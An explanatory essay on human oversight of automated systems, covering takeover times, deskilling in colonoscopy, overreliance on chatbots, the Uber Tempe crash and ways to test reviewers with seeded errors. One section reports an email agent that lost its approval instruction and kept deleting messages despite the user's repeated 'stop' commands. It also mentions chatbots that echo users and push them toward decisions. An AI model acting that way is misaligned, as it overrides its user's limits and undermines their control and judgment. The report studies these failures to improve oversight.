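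The harm from switching off the hospital tool is harder to notice. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Suppose 40 scans are waiting and a radiologist needs six minutes for each. If the radiologist goes back to reading them in order of arrival, a patient with a bleed who is 35th in the queue waits nearly three and a half hours. A hospital that switches off the tool because it missed one bleed in ten may therefore delay treatment for the nine in ten patients whose bleeds it would have found. The hospital could instead keep the tool's alerts and have a doctor check the remaining scans for urgency.

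If someone shuts down a payments system halfway through a transfer, the money may have left one account without reaching the other, and thousands of people may not receive their wages. A hurried repair can also make a fault worse. When trading software at the US firm Knight Capital went wrong in 2012, staff removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, which produced more faulty orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, most of it from trades made within 45 minutes.

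### The email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes telling it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost.

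The agent began deleting messages. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", all within about three minutes. It kept going until she ran to the computer it was on and stopped it there.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete emails". PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026) notes that the story is based on Yue's own posts and quotes a reply saying that the single word "stop" would have worked.

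OpenClaw's documentation makes the failure easy to believe. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message aborts a task only if it consists of a listed phrase and nothing else. By default, any other message sent during a task only steers the agent at its next step. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in a test version numbered 24 February, and the release notes give no reason. The current list would match three of Yue's four messages, but it would not match "stop deleting my email", which many people would type.

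Yue's original request was an instruction, which worked only as long as the model had it in memory and followed it. Yan uses the case to distinguish such instructions from enforced limits, which other software applies whatever the model does. If the agent's connection to the inbox had let it read and label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, users should stop some background processes by asking the agent to end them. This is a poor arrangement if the agent is misbehaving. A user with a phone would do better to revoke the agent's email access in the email provider's settings.

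How quickly a system stops also matters. An agent that deletes 200 messages a minute will delete 1,000 if it takes five minutes to stop. If deleted messages stay in a trash folder for 30 days, the user can spend an afternoon sorting through them rather than lose them permanently.

Yue called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake", but the test could hardly have revealed the problem, because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A realistic test would use a normal-sized inbox and include an attempt to stop the agent halfway through.

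### Taking over

Gaube and colleagues say that a safe handover requires enough situational awareness, which usually means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who only watch a system tend to lose this awareness, and the Air France pilots had to rebuild it while alarms were sounding.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which Green cites, Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this keeps happening, mainly in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, including the rare and difficult situations. They also ask operators to watch for failures, which people do badly when almost nothing happens. Meanwhile, the operators' skill fades because the machine does the routine work that used to maintain it. When they take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they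 need more skill than usual even though they are out of practice.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since it gives operators the least practice. French investigators found that the crew of flight 447 had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The rarity of software failures is therefore a poor reason for an organisation to cut its training budget.

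Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and less time if they had already practised a takeover.

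Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator, with no emergency and no time limit. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. At 100 km/h, the slowest would have travelled about 700 metres in that time.

Drivers who put their hands back on the wheel after automated driving need time to regain full control. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of these experiments used simulators and volunteers who knew that something would happen, so a driver who has been reading for an hour might do worse.

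Under UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems, the car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over in a planned handover, then slow down and stop if the driver does not respond. Stopping on a motorway is still risky, but less so than continuing with nobody driving.

Office work allows more time, but a caseworker who takes over 300 half-finished claims from software has a similar problem. She needs to know what the software has already done, which payments are due today and which results were uncertain. The software can keep a summary of this up to date while it runs, so that the summary is ready if the software fails.

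### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen, and the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000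 colonoscopies.

The unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Detection also fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which is what chance alone would tend to produce. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

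Another result makes loss of skill a less certain explanation. With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% from before the centres had it. If loss of skill were the only cause, it would have had to lower detection by more than the AI raised it. Busier clinics or a change in patients could have lowered detection after the AI was introduced, both with and without its help.

Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, they could still find adenomas but had got used to having help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors perform worse without AI after using it, and treats the Budzyń study's result as an early signal.

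*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study in Norway, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

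| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When the AI was no longer available, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

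The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also had not measurably benefited from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

The Norwegian study is too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Several of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

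The Polish arrangement is more relevant to hospitals, because few will permanently remove a useful tool. They are more likely to lose it for a day when the software fails, while their doctors are still used to working with it.

### Practice, drills and a staffed fallback

The most direct way to protect human skill is regular work without the software. If managers measure the results, they can also see whether the skill is fading. But during this work, patients or claimants go without a tool that may help them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 US colonoscopies in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill.

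Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the same difference applied at a clinic that does 200 of its 1,000 yearly examinations without AI, it would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients a year than if it always used AI. The true number may be lower, because they suspect that the doctors in the unassisted group of some trials had already grown used to AI. A clinic could also get some of the benefit of unassisted practice, with less risk of missing adenomas, by having the doctor look first and then turning on the AI for a second look.

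Drills suit situations that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on real cases. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. Airlines regularly send pilots back to simulators. A drill is most useful when staff do not know which fault is coming, because people who rehearse one known failure may just memorise the response. It should also include using the stop control, to check that the person on duty knows where it is and has permission to use it.

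A staffed fallback costs the most. Suppose software makes 2,000 benefit decisions a day and a caseworker needs ten minutes for each. Replacing the software would take about 48 people working seven hours a day, and an office that kept them all on standby would save nothing by automating. Twelve trained people could handle about 500 decisions a day. The office would need to agree in advance whose cases come first, perhaps those of new claimants with no other income, and to keep existing payments running in the meantime. The twelve would also have to decide real cases regularly, or after two years they would no longer have the skill to take over.

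Some skills are not worth the effort of maintaining. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about language models, because people use them for writing, reasoning and judgment. Someone who loses those abilities may also be unable to tell whether the software is right. Better models reduce the risk from unreliable answers, but people who rely on them could still lose their own judgment.

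### Handing over one's own judgment

The same worry applies to people who ask a chatbot about their own work, health or marriage. Nobody has appointed them as overseers or arranged drills for them. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance from dependence. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer or delegating something one shouldn't. Dependence is a lasting habit of replacing one's own judgment with the system's, and it can occur even when the system is usually right.

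Surveys link AI use with less critical thinking. In 2025 Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. Gerlich's study of 666 people in the UK, also from 2025, found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Neither study shows that AI was the cause, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more.

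Experiments give better evidence, though specifically about learning. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who had no chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

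Anthropic found something similar in 2026 with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Developers who asked the AI about concepts tended to score well, while those who had it write the code tended to score badly. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have scored better because they were keener to learn.

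### Conversations that Anthropic classed as disempowering

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, also from 2026, examined advice in about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It used an AI model to look for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. An example of such an action is sending a partner a message exactly as the chatbot wrote it, on a matter the person would normally decide for themselves.

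The model found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, and the rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Even at 1 in 6,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 16,000 a day with a severe risk of distorted actions.

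These figures measure risk, because Anthropic could seldom see what people did next, though some users returned to say they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. Users generally rated the risky conversations higher than others, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgment or plan. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse.

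### When delegation adds to a person's control

The opposite view is that delegation gives people more control over their lives. A manager does not lose agency by having an assistant, and until recently few people could afford one. Goldman describes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, whose AI agent arranged by email for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. This saved Greenstein some time without taking away anything he cared about. The gain may be much larger for someone who has trouble reading official letters, or who could not have answered a landlord's lawyer alone.

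Both views can be right because they are about handing over different things. Greenstein had already decided what he wanted, could easily tell whether he had got it, and could have phoned the cleaner himself. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, and then sends the message it writes, has handed over the decision about what she wants. She may also have no way to check the answer, because there is no standard test of whether a marriage should end.

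Asking for advice on such a question is not itself a loss of agency, as people have always taken their troubles to friends and priests. A chatbot can help by setting out options she had not considered or by questioning her account. But Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to agree with their users, and a model given only her side may repeat her first impression as if it were independent advice.

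Goldman also quotes Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives and had a client who wanted to automate all his messages to investors. The AI wrote well but could not detect when an investor was losing interest. They settled on having the AI draft each email and a person decide whether to send it.

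## Assigning responsibility and testing whether oversight works

Someone who reads an email drafted by AI and decides to send it can reasonably be held responsible for what it says. In larger systems, designers, managers and operators share control, but the public and the courts often look first at whoever was closest when something went wrong. An organisation therefore needs to decide who is responsible for what, and to find out whether the people it puts in charge can prevent harm.

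### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anybody intended it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indicator the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

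Operators do not always get the blame for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents came to light slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians had almost no way of noticing the fault. People are more likely to blame the operator straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

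### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classed her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

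The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if a crash was unavoidable. The design relied on Vasquez to act instead.

Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

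The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had contributed. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. People get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, and Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

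Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. According to NHPR, a prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that leaving her alone in the car had made a crash a matter of time.

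Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view of the danger and a working brake. If the NTSB is right about the phone, she deserves some blame. But other people decided to remove the second operator, leave the footage unwatched and disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. They had months to reconsider, and none of them faced criminal charges.

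Under a fairer rule, people answer for what they had the power to change. In a benefit office, the reviewer answers for reading the file, her manager for how many files she gets, the software's provider for what the screen leaves out, and the director for choosing to use the software. The office should write down these responsibilities before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to shift the blame.

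### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical answer to what would put people in control of a machine that acts on its own. It sets two conditions, which Crick also uses to explain why a person's presence is not enough. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. *Tracing* means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the consequences. That person may be a designer or a user, and does not need to approve each action.

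The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason to avoid hitting a pedestrian wherever she crossed, but the software could not account for one outside a crosswalk. Whether the car met the tracing condition is less clear. Vasquez was trained and knew the car could fail. But the NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so perhaps nobody understood how the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the lone driver would work together.

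One objection to the theory is that people's reasons conflict. A benefits agency wants to stop overpayments, while a claimant wants to pay her rent. Software that closely follows the agency's reasons may not account for hers, so the theory needs a separate moral argument about whose reasons count.

Others object that a system could meet both conditions even if nobody could stop it once it had started. Defenders can answer that this is sometimes acceptable, as with emergency braking, which people control beforehand through design and testing. That answer is weaker for a weapon that searches an area for hours, because much more can change after people decide to use it.

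Tracing responsibility to a person can also create a scapegoat. A company could train one employee thoroughly, have her sign a statement accepting responsibility, and blame her for every failure. If she understands the danger but cannot change the design or stop the system, she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The person held responsible therefore also needs the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

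### Autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

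The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and kind of target, then let the weapon find targets itself. Most new autonomous weapons need realistic testing, and senior officials must review them before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the senior review. Like Green's institutional oversight, this process puts much of the scrutiny before adoption, but the department reviews its own weapons and the public has no vote.

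The directive's wording is flexible because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the crew could die waiting for someone to approve each interception. But an outsider would struggle to test whether human oversight is "appropriate." Two officers could disagree about whether ten seconds with a target on a screen is enough, and they could not settle it by consulting the directive.

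Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, and Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Geneva group's mandate ran until the conventional weapons treaty's review conference in November 2026, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In their drafts, negotiators have combined the terms "judgement" and "control" in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without specifying how much of either is enough.

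Some critics think better wording would not solve the problem. Gaube and colleagues cite work in which Elke Schwarz questions whether meaningful human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible. An operator who sees only the targets the software has picked, and has seconds to assess them, may make an attack seem legitimate without adding any judgment.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use AI companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which it said current models were not reliable enough to run. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an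 appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The department argued that the law and the government, not a supplier, should set the limits on military force. It has a point, since voters cannot remove a company's executives. But US policy allows some weapons to attack without a person approving each target, so a promise to stay within the law does not rule out what Anthropic objected to. OpenAI reached its own agreement, under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit depends heavily on what the department considers "appropriate" judgment.

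### Start with the harm, then compare outcomes

Most organisations can test their oversight far more easily than an army can. They should begin by stating the harm they want to reduce. For a benefit office, that might be honest claimants going more than a week without money because of a wrong refusal.

The office then compares the results with and without the reviewer. It saves the software's output before she opens the file and saves her decision afterwards. Experienced staff decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing either result. They have plenty of time and call the claimant where necessary. The office uses their answers as the standard for judging both sets of results. If the software was wrong on 40 of 1,000 cases and the final decisions are wrong on 25, the reviewer has reduced the number of errors by 15.

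This does not show what happened to the claimants. The office could randomly assign half its cases to the usual review and half to a slower one, then count how many people in each group fell behind on their rent. Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado, which counted children's injuries, is a good example to follow.

### Forty of fifty seeded errors

Real errors may be too rare to show how well a reviewer catches them. An office can test reviewers by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports have long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people who approved an agent's commands used the same idea.

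Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. Fifty is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for percentages, gives the plausible range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.8), *n* is the number of seeded errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 67% to 89%. If the office required reviewers to catch at least 75%, this test would not show whether they do. With 160 caught out of 200, the interval would be about 74% to 85%, which still narrowly includes 75%.

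The formula also assumes that each error is a separate test of the same ability. If five reviewers had ten seeded errors each, four might have caught all ten and the fifth none. The total would still be 40 of 50, but the office would have a serious problem with one reviewer rather than a general one.

Seeded errors must resemble real ones. A refusal with the wrong name on it is easy to catch, so it makes reviewers look better than they are. Errors from past appeals are more realistic, but they include only mistakes that claimants noticed, so the office should also use errors found in its random samples. Some seeded cases should lack an important document, because reviewers also have to notice what is missing.

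The errors should also be rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An office that put an error in every second file would therefore find its reviewers more alert than they are on a normal day. Fifty errors spread over 5,000 files add only one percentage point to the error rate.

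No claimant should suffer because of the test. The office can use altered copies of old cases under invented names, and block any letter or payment that results. It should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not which files are false. If managers use the results mainly to punish individuals, reviewers will start looking for the planted files, and they may again take the blame for a workload they did not choose.

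### Wrong overrides and time per case

The office must measure false alarms as well as hits. If it also checks 200 cases that the software decided correctly and finds that reviewers overturned 12 of them, the false alarm rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%.

These two rates can be used to estimate how review would affect ordinary work. If 30 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% will correct 24 of them. They will also overturn about 58 of the 970 correct refusals, leaving 64 wrong decisions instead of 30. Ignoring staff costs, the review is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong payment (58 ÷ 24). If both do equal harm, it helps only when more than about 7% of refusals are wrong.

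The office should also record the time spent on each case and its place in the day's queue. If reviewers caught 27 of 30 seeded errors in the morning (90%) and 13 of 20 in the afternoon (65%), the overall rate of 80% would hide a drop that looks like fatigue. The test is small, so the office should repeat it before changing reviewers' hours. Time spent is not a reliable measure of attention on its own, since a file may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer is on the phone.

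### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Managers often quote the override rate because the software records it automatically. A low rate might mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking its outputs. Each reviewer below overrides 20 of 1,000 outputs.

| | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect reviewer, good software** | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
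| **Inattentive reviewer, poor software** | 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| **Reviewer who overrides at random** | 100 | 20 | 2 | 116 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 2%. The share of overrides that were right doesn't distinguish the first reviewer from the second either, because it leaves out the 180 errors that the second one missed. A manager can tell those two apart only by checking cases they did not override. A change in the override rate is more useful than the rate itself. If it falls from 5% to 1% in a month when nobody updated the software, the office should find out why.

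### The cases nobody appealed

The office should also take a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and contact the people affected, because the file may not show the error.

Suppose the office checks 300 refusals that were not appealed and finds that 12, or 4%, were wrong. If 9,000 people a year are refused and do not appeal, about 360 of them should have been paid, with a 95% interval of about 210 to 620. The office should pay the 12 people and reopen similar cases.

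Some people will not answer, and those in the worst trouble may be the hardest to reach. If only 150 of the 300 reply, the office should not assume the other 150 were treated correctly. It can ask an advice charity to help find them and publish the response rate with the result.

### Documenting one deployment

A test of oversight is easier to plan when everyone agrees on who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues offer a three-part template. The first part describes the task and the AI system, the second who oversees it and with what tools, and the third how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Developers, users and auditors can all fill in the template, leaving out entries that don't apply.

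One of their worked examples is software that scores recorded job interviews. It was trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, and it transcribes each applicant's answers and rates their fit for the job from 0 to 100%. The second column below condenses the original entries. The third, which uses invented figures, adds what an employer would need before testing the arrangement.

| Entry | In the hiring example | What the employer should add |
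|---|---|---|
| **Task and risk** | Assess applicants' fit without unfair discrimination | The harm to count: suitable applicants whom the employer rejects because of a bad transcript |
| **AI system** | Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English | The error rate for each group, measured on the employer's own recordings |
| **User** | A hiring manager, who may ignore the score | Time to watch the interviews: 10 minutes each |
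| **Oversight tools** | Warnings about poor audio and transcription errors, and a dashboard with fairness measures | A test that the warnings work |
| **Overseers** | The hiring manager for single applicants, a technician for overall performance, compliance officers for fairness | A named person and a deputy for each role |
| **Monitoring** | Check audio, accents and shifts in scores between groups | How often: every interview, and every Monday for the group figures |
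| **Decision** | Overseers use their training and discretion | A rule: ignore the score if more than 10% of the words are wrong |
| **Intervention** | Assess the applicant independently, or stop the software | Who can stop it without asking, and what happens to applicants already rejected |

The completed form shows that the hiring manager's duties conflict, because she has to fill the job quickly and is also the only person who checks each applicant's score. Every interview she watches delays the hire. Baum and Laux's concern about operators who oversee their own work applies here, so someone else should check a sample of her decisions.

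The original entry on decisions is also too vague to test, because almost anything overseers do complies if they may use their discretion. With a written limit of 10%, the employer can seed the queue with recordings in which an actor gives strong answers over a bad connection, then count how often the manager sets the score aside. Gaube and colleagues offer the template as a starting point and present no evidence that using it reduces harm, so an employer should treat a completed form as a plan for the test.

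### What auditors and regulators look for

Auditors should ask for evidence that the oversight worked, as well as the policy that describes it. Uber had cameras that could have revealed violations of its rule against using phones. The company would have passed a checklist that covered only whether the rule and the cameras existed. A better auditor would have asked who last watched the footage, what they saw and what they changed.

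The NTSB similarly recommended that Arizona require anyone who wants to test a self-driving car to submit an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that the state have experts assess the application. At the time of the crash, Arizona had no such process for cars with a person inside.

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. According to the EDPB, the action will cover tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. It will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The first of these rights was also at issue in the Dutch fine on Uber. The action will start during 2027, and national authorities will choose whether to take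 part.

An employer should therefore have evidence that its recruiter actually makes the decision, and be able to tell a rejected applicant how the tool reached her score. Employers in countries that don't take part must still follow the same law.

Spain has added a duty for companies to answer requests from existing staff within 30 working days under Royal Decree 723/2026, according to Rijo's *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (2026). Such requests could give workers and their unions information that a regulator would otherwise have to seek.

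Regulators still lack an agreed test for good oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal criteria are hard to measure and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. The AI Act, for instance, does not say what share of errors a reviewer must catch. An organisation therefore has to choose its own pass mark and be ready to defend it. It should set the mark before the test, because a score such as 67% can look acceptable once the result is known.

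### When the test fails

The right response depends on why reviewers missed the errors. If they catch most errors early in the day but few later on, or spend less time than a careful check needs, they should get fewer cases. The office can hire more reviewers or send them only the cases where a review helps most. Reminding reviewers to pay attention costs less but doesn't give them more time.

If reviewers miss the same kind of error regardless of the time of day, they may lack the information to see it. A hiring manager who sees only a score cannot know that the software misheard the applicant. Giving her the transcript and the recording together may fix this, and the organization can check by deliberately planting errors again.

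Sometimes reviewers have enough time and information but still cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The organisation can then stop the software from recommending decisions and use it only to collect documents or flag missing ones. People would have to decide the cases themselves, so the organisation should first check that they do this better than the software. If they do worse and the law allows automation, the organisation may protect those affected better by removing the reviewer and improving the software and the appeals process.

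The organisation should withdraw the system if serious harm continues and none of these changes reduces it enough. It should also withdraw the system while it looks for the cause if people could otherwise lose their homes or their lives. Someone outside the project should have the authority to order the withdrawal, because the people who built or bought the system have the most to lose by admitting that it failed.

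Uber's self-driving unit adopted several of these remedies only after Herzberg's death. Arizona's governor suspended its tests eight days after the crash. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators again, and the one behind the wheel no longer had to take notes on the system. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber had found that it could prevent the radar interference simply by changing the frequency of its own radars.
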